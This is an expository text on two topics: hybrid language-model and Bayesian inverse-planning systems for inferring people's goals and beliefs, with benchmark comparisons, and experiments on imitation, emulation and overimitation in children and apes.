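Inverse planning can consider several explanations of an agent's behaviour at once, but someone first has to describe the agent's world as a grid with known goals and costs. A language model can read about almost any everyday situation without this preparation, but it often fails to use what it has worked out, as in the example of Mary and the mouldy crisps.

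Several groups have therefore divided the work between a language model and a separate procedure. The language model turns a scene into a list of events, proposes goals and beliefs that might explain them, and estimates how likely each event would be under each proposal. The procedure stores the proposals, applies Bayes' rule to the estimates, and carries the results forward to the next event.

### A man looks in the fridge

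Suppose Ravi comes home from work, looks in the fridge, closes it without taking anything, and picks up his coat and wallet. The fridge has leftover pizza but no milk, because his flatmate finished the milk while he was out. What did Ravi want, and what did he expect to find?

The language model lists Ravi's actions and notes what he could see at each point. It then proposes three explanations: he wants milk and expects to find some, he wants milk but thinks there is none, or he wants the pizza. Suppose it gives these starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and estimates that Ravi would open the fridge with probability 0.9 if he expected milk or wanted pizza, and 0.1 if he wanted milk but thought there was none. The procedure then updates the starting probabilities by Bayes' rule.

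Ravi has now seen the shelves, so the language model has to update its estimate of his beliefs before predicting his next action. If he wanted milk, he now knows there is none, and if he wanted pizza, he knows it is there. He would close the fridge empty-handed with probability 0.9 if he wanted milk and 0.05 if he wanted pizza. He would then take his coat and wallet with probability 0.3 if he wanted milk, since he might go to the shop, and 0.05 if he wanted pizza.

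| Explanation | At the start | Opens the fridge | Closes it empty-handed | Takes coat and wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants milk, expected to find some | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Wants milk, expected to find none | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wants the pizza | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The procedure infers that Ravi wanted milk and had wrongly expected to find some. Anyone who doubts the answer can look up which estimate produced it.

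### From fixed models to models that choose their own variables

Chuanyang Jin and colleagues built an early system of this kind, BIP-ALM, for the test they introduced in *MMToM-QA* (2024). In the test, a person looks for something at home, shown partly on video and described partly in text, and the system must choose the more likely of two hypotheses about the person's goal and belief. BIP-ALM converts the video and text into a single symbolic record of where things are and what the person does. A language model, fine-tuned on such records, then estimates how probable the person's actions would be under each hypothesis.

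In a later comparison, BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o alone answered 44.0%, which is worse than guessing. But BIP-ALM assumes a single person, and on *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a test with several people, it scored 33.9% while GPT-4o scored 63.6%. LIMP, the method designed for that test, scored 76.6%. It also estimates whether people want to help or hinder each other and what they believe about each other's goals. Both methods take their hypotheses from the questions, and the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers had evaluated them only on multiple-choice questions.

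A different design uses the language model only as a translator. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes how the language model turns a statement such as "she thinks the key might be in the second box" into epistemic logic, a notation for who knows or believes what. Ordinary inverse planning then infers the agent's goals, beliefs and plans from its movements, and the system checks how well the statement fits them. Lance Ying and colleagues compared a model of this type, which they call a language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind, with people who watched an agent search boxes for keys. The model's ratings of statements about the agent's beliefs were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were. The planner makes the likelihoods more dependable, but it still needs a maze with known rules.

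Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, tried to remove the need for a researcher to choose the variables. Their program starts with a small model of the agent and scores it by a formula:

utility = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

Uncertainty is measured as entropy, which is 0 when the program gives one answer all the probability and 0.693 when it splits the probability evenly between two. The constant α sets the penalty for each extra variable. If the utility is too low, the program adds whichever variable raises it most, such as a goal or a belief. If the utility is still too low, the program extends the model one step further back in the story.

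In one of the stories, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her knowing, and she begins to arrange them for a customer. AutoToM's initial model had two variables, what she observed and what she believed, and it gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought the roses were fresh. After a penalty of 0.04 for the two variables, the model's utility was −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. The program then added her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses presumably thinks they are fresh.

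With the same penalty per variable, the larger model would pass the threshold once it gave either answer a probability of about 0.67, even if that answer was wrong, because the formula rewards confidence and does not measure accuracy. The example also shows a drawback of turning stories into variables. A reader knows from the words "unbeknownst to her" that Kavya had not seen the damage, but the initial model treated this as an open question.

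The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five tests. In the last column, researchers specified the variables for each test by hand.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o | AutoToM, variables set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (false-belief stories) | 77.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| BigToM (short everyday stories) | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| MMToM-QA (searches at home) | 44.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
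| MuMA-ToM (several people) | 63.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 50.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 | 82.7 |

AutoToM did almost as well as the hand-built versions. It gained least on BigToM, where another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 86.3% on its own. It gained most on long records of household searches and on nested beliefs, so the explicit model seems to help most when there is a lot to keep track of.

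Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues introduced thought tracing in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025). The language model writes several hypotheses about what a person is thinking, using ordinary sentences instead of a fixed set of variables. At each new event, it updates every hypothesis, then estimates how likely the person's action would be if that hypothesis were true, much as in Ravi's case. Sentences can express thoughts that a grid of squares and food trucks cannot, but no planner checks the estimates, so the result depends entirely on how well the language model predicts what people would do.

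### A roommate's bag

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, July 2026) reports the most detailed test of a joint system. Its program, MENTIS, requires no training and keeps a single best guess about each person's mind instead of probabilities. In one scene, Amy has to finish a painting tonight. Her roommate Lisa drops a sports bag on the chair at Amy's desk, hiding the drawing board, and says she thought Amy was done for the day. Earlier that week, Lisa had told Amy to ask before moving her things. The program has to choose from six options for what Amy should do. The two best are for Amy to ask Lisa to move the bag and for Amy to move it herself.

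MENTIS has a language model work through the scene in stages:

1. It records the physical scene and the people's minds, including Lisa's false belief and her rule about her things.
2. It works out what Amy can perceive. She can hear Lisa's remark but can't see the drawing board.
3. It separates each option into a physical act and the meaning of that act for the people involved.
4. It predicts how each option would change the scene and everyone's state of mind.
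5. It rates each outcome for physical plausibility, fit with Amy's beliefs and goals, and social appropriateness.

A fixed rule then picks the option with the highest combined rating. Either option would clear the chair, but moving the bag herself would break Lisa's rule and harm the friendship, so the program should choose asking.

Fei and Zhao tested eight language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 448 fictional scenes: 320 in text, 100 in images and 28 in video with sound. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each answer letter and are close to the percentage of correct answers here. The table gives the average of the eight models and the scores of the weakest and strongest under the full method.

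| Method | Average | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the options but no story | 31.3 | 29.7 | 33.2 |
| Answers directly | 63.3 | 56.9 | 69.6 |
| Reasons step by step | 74.6 | 68.0 | 79.2 |
| Reasons six times and takes a majority vote | 77.9 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| Writes free-form notes on the situation | 80.3 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Fills in a structured record of the scene and minds | 82.6 | 77.0 | 87.5 |
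| Full MENTIS | 87.9 | 84.9 | 90.7 |

People scored 98.5 on the same task. The full method beat direct answering by 24.6 points on average, but step-by-step reasoning, which needs no explicit model of minds, accounted for 11.3 of those points. Imagining and comparing the outcomes raised the score by 5.3 points over using the structured record alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full method beat direct answering by 26.4 points in scenes about relations between people and by 14.0 in scenes about objects. We would expect this difference if the records of people's minds were helping.

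Hiding those records reduced the average to 75.8, which Fei and Zhao take as evidence that a model of minds is necessary. However, the step that rates outcomes works from the records and isn't given the original story, so hiding them removes facts that a model answering directly can still read. The drop shows how heavily MENTIS depends on its records. The comparison with note-taking and voting is better evidence of what the records add.

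The paper's claim that these scores measure how well a machine predicts people is also doubtful. The scenes are invented, and the annotators marked the most defensible option as correct. A real student with a painting due might just move the bag. The question about Amy is what she ought to do, and the human score of 98.5 shows that people agree on the answer.

### Where the errors come from

The probabilities in Ravi's case cover only the explanations that the language model generated and add up to one, so nothing in the calculation showed that an explanation was missing. Suppose he was about to go shopping and looked in the fridge to see what he needed. If the model had given this explanation the same starting probability as "wants milk, expected to find some", and put the chance of him taking his coat and wallet at 0.9, the new explanation would have ended with a probability of 0.74, and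 the original answer would have fallen from 0.94 to 0.25.

Estimates can also go wrong when the language model attributes information from the story to a character who lacks it. Because the story says the milk is gone, the model might put the chance that someone who wants milk opens the fridge at 0.1, whatever he expects to find. With the other estimates unchanged, the final probability that Ravi expected to find none would be 0.32 instead of 0.05. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it takes the estimates as given. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, gets likelihoods wrong when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a mental variable that matters.

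To locate the errors in MENTIS, Fei and Zhao replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's output with the human annotators' version, one stage at a time. Its overall score was 90.7.

| Stage with the annotators' version | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|
| Record of the scene and minds | 2.8 |
| What the person can perceive | 1.7 |
| Meaning of each option | 0.7 |
| How each option changes the scene and minds | 3.5 |
| All four | 6.3 |

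The gains from replacing each stage separately add up to 8.7, more than the 6.3 from replacing all four together, because a mistake in an early stage often causes another later. Fei and Zhao conclude that predicting how things change is the main bottleneck. This may be right, but the annotators' predictions also reveal more of the answer. For the option where Amy moves the bag herself, the annotators predict a broken rule and a damaged relationship, which comes close to marking the option wrong.

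MENTIS also predicts only one step ahead, whereas trust and resentment build up over many encounters. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a system that interprets a series of earlier events, carries a person's mental state from each to the next, and uses it to predict their behaviour in the final event. Such a system could account for a grudge, but an early mistake about someone's feelings could distort every later prediction.

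### Better language models and higher bills

If language models keep improving, an explicit model of minds might become unnecessary, and the scores give this some support. MENTIS improved on direct answers by 28.0 points with GPT-4.1 but by 21.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol. *AutoToM*, a summary on the research website Paper Notes, gives a later average of 82.4% for AutoToM, against 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 73.9% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. o3-mini closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and AutoToM without an explicit model of minds.

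But a stronger model has fewer errors left to remove. Compared with voting over six attempts, MENTIS removed 44% of GPT-4.1's shortfall from a perfect score and 43% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Across all eight models, it removed between 43% and 52%, with no sign of a decline in the stronger ones. GPT-4.1 with the full method scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with voting. Better language models can also improve the joint systems. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) used small models trained for inverse planning to guide models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and found that results improved with size.

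These gains require a lot of computation. Suppose a language model proposes three things an agent might have seen, three beliefs and three goals. Even if it ignores the agent's earlier beliefs, it has to estimate 3 probabilities for what the agent saw, 9 for the beliefs that could follow and 9 for the action given each belief and goal, or 21 for a single action. Dropping one implausible sighting reduces this to 17. AutoToM removes such unlikely hypotheses, and when Zhang and colleagues turned that step off, it used 53% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) with similar accuracy. Considering every moment in the story also took more computation, and it made the answers worse because it included irrelevant events.

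MENTIS needs about 21 language model calls per scene if it handles each option separately, counting a physical and a mental prediction for each. Fei and Zhao argue that extra computation doesn't explain its lead over voting, but they compared it with a vote over only six attempts and did not publish the token totals. A vote over 21 attempts would be a fairer comparison, although going from one attempt to six added only 3.3 points.

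### Acting on a guess

All these tests require only answers, but an agent among others also has to act. In 2024 Logan Cross and colleagues built Hypothetical Minds, a language-model agent that plays games with other agents. It writes down hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses each to predict what that player will do next. It scores each hypothesis by whether its predictions come true, and plans its own moves around the best one. In a range of competitive and cooperative games, it did better than earlier language-model agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning. Removing the step that tests hypotheses made it worse at the more complex games.

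The success of Hypothetical Minds is encouraging after Llama-2 failed to act on its own predictions. However, as Zhang and colleagues note, Hypothetical Minds infers strategies and doesn't specifically infer individual mental states. Its success supports keeping several hypotheses and testing them against behaviour, but provides little evidence about whether those hypotheses must separate what a player wants from what it believes.

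In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a helper that represents a partner's goals and infers them from the partner's actions and instructions. A language model estimates how likely an instruction would be if the partner had a given plan. The helper then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that remain possible, so it can help before it is sure which goal the partner has. Similarly, Ravi's flatmate can hand him a shopping bag without working out whether he came home for milk or to check what to buy, because the bag helps in either case.

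## What do children do that other apes do not when they learn from others?

Dennett and Lambert cited experiments on children and chimpanzees by Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007). *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* tested two explanations of why people are cleverer than other apes. If people simply have more general intelligence, with better memory and faster learning, children too young for school should outdo apes at every kind of task. If people have instead evolved special abilities for learning from those around them, these children should outdo apes only at social tasks. The researchers favoured the second explanation, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

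### One set of tests for three species

Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 children aged two and a half from a German city. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks included tracking a reward as cups changed places, picking the larger of two amounts and fetching something with a stick. The social tasks included following a person's gaze, using a pointing gesture to find a reward and copying a way of getting food or a toy out of a tube. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

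| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social tasks, average | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, and 74% of the chimpanzees used a stick to reach a reward, compared with 23% of the children. But the children were better at inferring causes they couldn't see. When an experimenter shook two cups and one rattled, the children found the reward 85% of the time and the chimpanzees 61%. Because of this, Herrmann and colleagues admit that their results could also mean that people are better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's goals and perceptions.

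The social average gives equal weight to its three groups of tasks, so social learning accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. The social learning test consisted of only three trials, each with a different tube. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) repeated the tests with 18 monkeys and counted a trial as solved only if the monkey used the demonstrator's method. If Herrmann and colleagues scored their apes the same way, an ape that watched, understood that there was food inside and got it out by another method would have failed. The largest difference in the table may therefore be a difference in imitation.

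The monkeys' results also cast doubt on the theory-of-mind scores. Macaques got 59% on those tasks and baboons 57%, well above the chimpanzees and not far below the children. Schmitt and colleagues point out that an animal can follow a gaze by reflex, and can pick the cup a person is trying to open just because her hand is near it. They don't conclude that monkeys understand minds better than apes do. Lemurs did well too. *The lemur baseline* reports that every other species in its comparison except mouse lemurs outperformed the great apes on this scale. These tasks seem to be a poor measure of how richly an animal represents other minds, and none of them tests false belief.

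Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to comparing children with captive apes. The children in Herrmann's study were two years old and lived with their families, while the apes were between three and 21 and lived in institutions. The children had also spent their lives among people who point at things. In an earlier study of pointing, two of the apes, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, had grown up in human surroundings. The apes as a group did worse than the children, but Leavens later looked at those two alone and found that they did about as well as the children.

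Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and the children also sat behind a plastic window during the tests. The children were shyer than the apes, so nervousness around strangers can't easily explain why the apes did worse. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, also cite a study in which mother-reared and nursery-reared chimpanzees did equally well on 13 of the 16 tasks. However, both groups were captive, and neither had a childhood much like a German toddler's. The battery shows a real difference between these children and these apes, but it can't show how much of it comes from genes and how much from upbringing.

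### Rakes, tubes and boxes

In *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (1993), Katherine Nagell and colleagues tested what chimpanzees and two-year-old children take from a demonstration. The chimpanzees and children saw something they wanted out of reach, with a rake beside it. Some watched a person use the rake with its teeth down, which is clumsy because small things slip between the teeth. Others watched a person turn it over and use the solid edge. The children copied the method they had seen, even when it was the clumsy one. The chimpanzees did the same thing whichever method they had watched, but those that had seen either demonstration did better than those that had seen none.

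So the chimpanzees learned something from the demonstrator, probably that a rake can bring things closer, and then worked out for themselves how to use it. This is emulation in the textbook sense. In *The social learning of tool use by orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus)*, Call and Tomasello found that 16 orangutans also behaved identically after two different demonstrations.

*Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* describes an experiment that separated an action from its result. Some chimpanzees and children saw a person make the movements that open a tube, but the tube stayed shut; others saw only the opened tube, and others saw both the movements and the result. The tube could open in the middle or at the ends, so the researchers could tell what each observer had learned. The chimpanzees mainly reproduced the result, while the children often reproduced the person's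 actions.

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten tested whether the choice between imitation and emulation depends on what the observer can see. A demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box and then into an opening at the front, where it reached a reward. The first step was useless because a barrier inside the box kept the stick away from the reward. Young chimpanzees usually copied both steps when the box was opaque, but tended to leave out the useless one when the box was transparent and they could see the barrier (summarized in Horner and Whiten 2007). Children aged three and four copied the useless step with both boxes.

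On this task, the chimpanzees were more efficient than the children. They also learned in different ways in different circumstances, so the old claim that children imitate and apes emulate is too simple. A sceptic might add that chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes. They may have learned from the demonstration only where to poke, without copying any movement.

But chimpanzees can pass on a particular method. In another experiment, researchers taught one chimpanzee to get food by lifting a door and another to get it by sliding the same door. Each then served as a model for a second chimpanzee, which served as a model for a third, and so on. The last animals in these chains of five and six still used the method that had started their chain, although some chimpanzees without a model found one or the other method for themselves. *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture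 for child and chimpanzee* uses such results to question the view that chimpanzees are mere emulators, interested only in results. It also reports that chimpanzees failed to reproduce what they saw in experiments with no visible model, although a pure emulator shouldn't need one.

### Trying and failing

An animal can copy a result without considering what anyone wanted. A chimpanzee that sees a rake move food learns that rakes can move food, and it might learn the same thing if the wind moved the rake. To test whether observers work out what another agent was trying to do, a researcher needs a demonstration in which the agent fails to do it.

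In 1995, Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-old children an adult who tried to do something with a toy and failed. In one case, the adult pulled at the ends of a small dumbbell, but his hand slipped off each time. When the children got the toys, they completed the actions he had failed to complete about as often as children who had seen him succeed, and far more often than children who had only seen him handle the toys. In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers made the same slipping movements. Children were six times as likely to pull the dumbbell apart after watching a person as after watching the device.

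Meltzoff concluded that the children had understood what the adult meant to do. The comparison with the device supports him, because the dumbbell and the slipping were the same in both cases. However, in 2002 Chi-Tai Huang, Cecilia Heyes and Tony Charman found that with some of the toys, children often completed the action after only seeing the relevant parts close together, without seeing anyone try. So infants do learn from other people's failed attempts, but some of the children may have learned mostly about the toys.

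Herrmann's battery had a similar task, in which a person tried and failed to open one of two cups and the child or ape then chose a cup. Children picked the cup the person had tried to open 85% of the time, chimpanzees 59% and orangutans 56%. The apes did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. But the baboons in Schmitt's study picked the right cup 82% of the time, perhaps because they had taken part in choice experiments before.

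### The lamp and the blanket

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király asked in 2002 whether infants copy an odd action more when the circumstances don't explain it. They had 27 infants, all 14 months old, watch a woman lean forward and switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Her hands lay free on the table for some infants and were busy holding a blanket around her shoulders for others.

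A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands used their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen busy hands. Gergely and colleagues suggested that the infants were reasoning about efficiency. If a woman uses her head because her hands are full, an infant whose hands are free can use them instead. If her hands are free and she still uses her head, doing so must have some advantage. Inverse planning follows the same logic. Gweon (2024), in *Social Learning*, cites the experiment as evidence that infants imitate an action when it seems a rational means to the goal, rather than copying everything.

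Later experiments have cast doubt on this reading. Markus Paulus and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that an infant who leans over a table has to support herself with her hands. The woman with free hands had hers on the table, so an infant could match her posture, but an infant couldn't match the movement of the woman in the blanket. They tested 95 infants in five conditions and found that whether an infant could match the movement mattered more than whether the movement was efficient. In 2012 Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested that the blanket simply distracts infants from the head movement. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were in the two conditions, the result reversed.

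In 2013 Király, Csibra and Gergely replicated the original pattern, but only when the woman first looked at and spoke to the infant. When infants merely happened to see her switch on the lamp, they didn't distinguish between free and busy hands. Researchers disagree about whether the effect comes from infants reasoning about the woman's choices.

The effect also does not seem to be unique to humans. David Buttelmann and colleagues reported in 2007 that six chimpanzees raised by people copied an unusual method more often when the demonstrator could have used an easier one. If infants do reason about efficiency in this task, some chimpanzees apparently can too.

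### Steps that do nothing

Copying a step that plainly has no effect on the outcome is called overimitation. In 2007, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to stop children from doing it. They first trained children of about three to five to recognise pointless steps. For example, an adult would tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and the child earned praise for saying that the feather was silly. The children then watched an adult open an unfamiliar puzzle object using both necessary and unnecessary actions, and they copied the unnecessary ones anyway. They still copied them when the experimenter told them to do only what they had to, and when they thought the experiment was over and they were just helping to check the object.

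Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume an adult's deliberate actions are part of how a new object works. As this explanation predicts, children overimitated less when the unnecessary action involved a part that was physically disconnected from the rest of the object. In that case, they relied on their own knowledge of causes rather than on what they had seen the adult do.

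A child could arrive at the same behaviour by inference, since adults generally know more about boxes than children do. Suppose a child thinks a step has a 0.3 probability of being necessary. She expects an adult who knows the box to perform a necessary step with probability 0.95 and an unnecessary one with probability 0.1. After she sees the adult perform the step, Bayes' rule raises her estimate from 0.3 to 0.80. If she thought the adult was playing, and would perform an unnecessary step with probability 0.6, her estimate would rise only to 0.40.

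Suppose the box is transparent, so the child starts with a probability of only 0.05 that the step is necessary. Watching a competent adult do it still raises this to 0.33. Copying remains sensible, because poking a stick into a hole takes two seconds and leaving out a necessary step could lose her the prize. So a child can overimitate because she has a good model of other people's knowledge. This explanation fits some of Lyons's results less well than others, because it predicts that children who are told to leave out unnecessary steps will become more selective.

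Another explanation is that children think the useless step is part of doing the task properly. Ben Kenward and colleagues reported in 2011 that preschoolers said people ought to perform an unnecessary action, though they couldn't say why it would help. In later experiments, children protested when a puppet left out such an action. A child who thinks she is learning a rule, like the rules of a game, isn't mistaken about cause and effect.

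Copying every step helps when nobody can see what a step is for, even though it looks foolish with a puzzle box. Joseph Henrich's example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and leave some of it to stand for two days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, so a cook who skipped the other steps would notice nothing wrong. The remaining poison might harm her family only after years of meals. An emulator who wanted only soft, mild food would therefore skip the steps that make it safe.

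Small differences in copying accuracy also compound over generations. If each learner has a 5% chance of losing any given step of a ten-step technique, all ten steps survive one generation 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and five generations 8% of the time. If the chance of losing a step is 1%, all ten survive five generations 61% of the time. An emulator can restore lost steps when the purpose of each step is visible, but otherwise only faithful copying preserves the technique long enough for anyone to improve it.

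Apes emulate readily, and in these experiments they often did so more than children, so emulation in the textbook sense can't be what sets children apart. This is one reason to read Dennett and Lambert's "social emulation" broadly. Children copy actions whose purpose they don't understand, complete actions that others try and fail to finish, and adjust what they do to who is acting and why.

### When adults copy and when they infer

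Adults also have to choose between copying what someone did and pursuing that person's goal. In 2020 Caroline Charpentier, Kiyohito Iigaya and John O'Doherty published a task that separates the two. A participant watches another player choose between slot machines that pay out coloured tokens. Only one colour is worth money at any time, and the valuable colour changes without notice. Only the other player knows which colour is valuable, but the participant can see how often each machine pays out each colour.

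Suppose the machines pay out as follows:

| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The other player has been choosing C for several rounds. Then, when A is out of order, he chooses B over C. Machine B is better than C only for red tokens, so red must now be the valuable colour. On the participant's turn, B is out of order. She will play C if she copies the other player's most frequent choice, but if she infers his goal she will play A, which gives red tokens four times as often as C, even though she hasn't seen anyone choose it.

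Charpentier and colleagues modelled people as mixing the two strategies. In outline, the model is:

P(choice) = w × P(choice if pursuing the inferred goal) + (1 − w) × P(choice if copying past choices)

The weight w on inferring the goal goes up when the evidence about the goal is clear and down when copying looks more reliable. Suppose a participant would choose A with probability 0.8 if she only inferred the goal and 0.3 if she only copied. She then chooses A with probability 0.70 when w is 0.8 and 0.40 when w is 0.2. If every machine paid out a similar mixture of colours, the other player's choice would reveal little about which colour he wanted, but a participant could still benefit from his knowledge by copying him.

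This model explained people's choices better than either strategy did alone. People favoured whichever strategy was more reliable at the time. Brain scans during the task showed that activity in several regions varied with how reliable it was to infer the goal. One of these regions was the temporoparietal junction, which other studies have linked to thinking about what people believe. A second, preregistered study with new participants gave the same results.

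The task makes inferring a goal unusually easy, since there are only three possible goals and the other player is never mistaken. "Copying" here also means choosing the same machine, not reproducing somebody's movements, and no participant had to decide whether to include a useless step. But relying on the more informative strategy fits the behavior of Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees, who copied more when they couldn't see inside the box. The children did not switch. They may have trusted the adult more than what they could see, or thought they were learning a custom.

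### Do children have a richer model of other minds?

Dennett and Lambert suggest that children have a richer intuitive psychology than apes. Meltzoff's experiments with failed attempts fit this suggestion, and so does the inference that an adult who performs an odd step probably knows something. Gweon describes an account of this sort, inferential social learning, in which people use their understanding of minds to learn from others and to help others learn. It can explain why children copy closely in one situation and loosely in another without assuming a separate ability for each.

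However, apes may understand more about minds than their scores on Herrmann's tests suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where an agent wrongly thought an object was, although the chimpanzees knew it had gone. The article treats this as evidence that they understand false belief, at least implicitly. Chimpanzees also take account of what group members can see, and direct information towards those who lack it.

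The children's ages also pose a problem for this explanation. Most children still fail the Sally-Anne false-belief task at two and a half, the age at which the German children far outscored the chimpanzees on social learning. If a richer understanding of belief produced this gap, children must be able to use that understanding for copying well before they can use it to pass the Sally-Anne task.

### Or a new kind of social ability?

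Michael Tomasello, who also worked on Herrmann's study, argues that people have abilities and motives, which he calls shared intentionality, that other apes lack altogether. These include forming a joint goal with somebody, as two people do when they carry a table, and sharing attention and experience for its own sake. On this view, a child who copies a useless step is doing something together with the adult, the way "we" do it, while a chimpanzee watching the same person only wants the food.

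In 2006 Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello compared 32 children aged 18 to 24 months with three young chimpanzees in games and tasks that needed two players. When the adult partner suddenly stopped playing, the children often tried to get him to start again, sometimes even in games with no goal other than playing. The chimpanzees never did. But three chimpanzees is a very small sample, and Leavens and colleagues point to later studies in which chimpanzees did show the behavior that was supposed to distinguish children from them.

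Tomasello and colleagues claimed that apes point to ask for things, but never just to inform others or share an interest. Leavens and colleagues list apes that apparently did, including Washoe, a chimpanzee who pointed in answer to questions, and the bonobo Kanzi. Most of these apes had grown up with people or learned some form of language. Defenders of the claim replied that the apes may have had other motives. Leavens and colleagues call this a double standard, because researchers can't ask one-year-olds about their motives either.

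They go too far when they argue that claims about hidden mental causes can't be tested at all because no instrument measures an intention. Scientists often infer causes they can't observe, and a claim about a motive can fail if it predicts the wrong behaviour in a new situation. But the double standard is a real problem. If an ape's pointing has to meet a stricter test than a child's, the comparison can't establish that only the child has the motive.

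Gergely and Csibra proposed a different ability, natural pedagogy. They think infants are born ready to be taught. When an adult makes eye contact, says the infant's name or speaks in the sing-song voice people use with babies, the infant expects to learn something that holds generally, not just a fact about the toy at hand. This would explain why eye contact and speech mattered in the 2013 version of the lamp experiment.

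The best-known evidence comes from a mistake that infants of about ten months often make. If an adult hides a toy several times under cup A and then, in full view, under cup B, they keep looking under A. József Topál, working with Gergely, Csibra and others, reported in 2008 that infants made this mistake much less often when the adult didn't look at or talk to them. The researchers suggested that infants normally take the repeated hiding as a lesson about where toys of this kind belong.

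The signals might also work simply because they attract attention. Joanna Szufnarowska and colleagues found in 2014 that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze just as well after the adult shivered, which is attention-grabbing but doesn't invite anyone to learn. Children in Lyons's experiment also copied useless steps even when they thought nobody was teaching them any more. So teaching signals help infants learn, but it is less certain that infants interpret them as teaching, or that faithful copying depends on them.

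### Or an ability that culture builds?

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Cecilia Heyes draws a more radical conclusion from the influence of upbringing. She argues that children learn how to imitate and how to understand minds from the people around them, much as they learn to read. Learning to read builds a mechanism in the brain that no one is born with. According to Heyes, people differ genetically from chimpanzees in more modest ways. They are more tolerant of others, pay more attention to faces and voices, and have more powerful general abilities to learn and remember.

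To copy a facial expression, an infant has to connect the sight of another person's face with the feeling of moving her own, which she can't see. Heyes thinks she learns this connection from experience, for instance when a parent smiles back at her. Adults' automatic copying changes with training. In a 2005 study by Heyes and colleagues, people practised opening their hand when they saw a hand close, and closing it when they saw one open. A day later, their usual tendency to copy hand movements had disappeared.

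Researchers now also have more reason to doubt that newborns can copy facial expressions, a claim Meltzoff and Keith Moore made famous in 1977. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first nine weeks and reported in 2016 that the infants were no more likely to produce an expression after seeing it than after seeing a different one.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied the understanding of minds in deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up while a new sign language was still forming. Those who had learned the language early in its history had few signs for thinking and knowing, and did worse on false-belief tasks than younger signers. Over the next two years, they picked up more of these signs and did better on the tasks. The study had few participants, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that this understanding matures by itself in early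 childhood.

Jennifer Clegg and Kathleen Corriveau make a milder version of the cultural argument in their commentary on Lake and colleagues' article. They accept that infants everywhere may start with the same core abilities, but say that culture soon updates them. Children in the United States, China and Iran all get better at false-belief tasks, but at different ages. In communities that expect children to learn by watching, preschoolers do better on tests of observational learning than children from Western, industrialised countries. Chinese-American children pay more attention than European-American children to whether several people agree when deciding what to copy.

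Overimitation, or copying useless steps, varies as well. Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli found it in 2010 among children in Bushman communities in southern Africa, so it isn't a product of Western schooling. But Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett reported in 2015 that children of the Aka, a foraging people of the Congo Basin, hardly overimitated, while children of their farming neighbours, the Ngandu, did it much more. Aka adults overimitated more than Aka children did.

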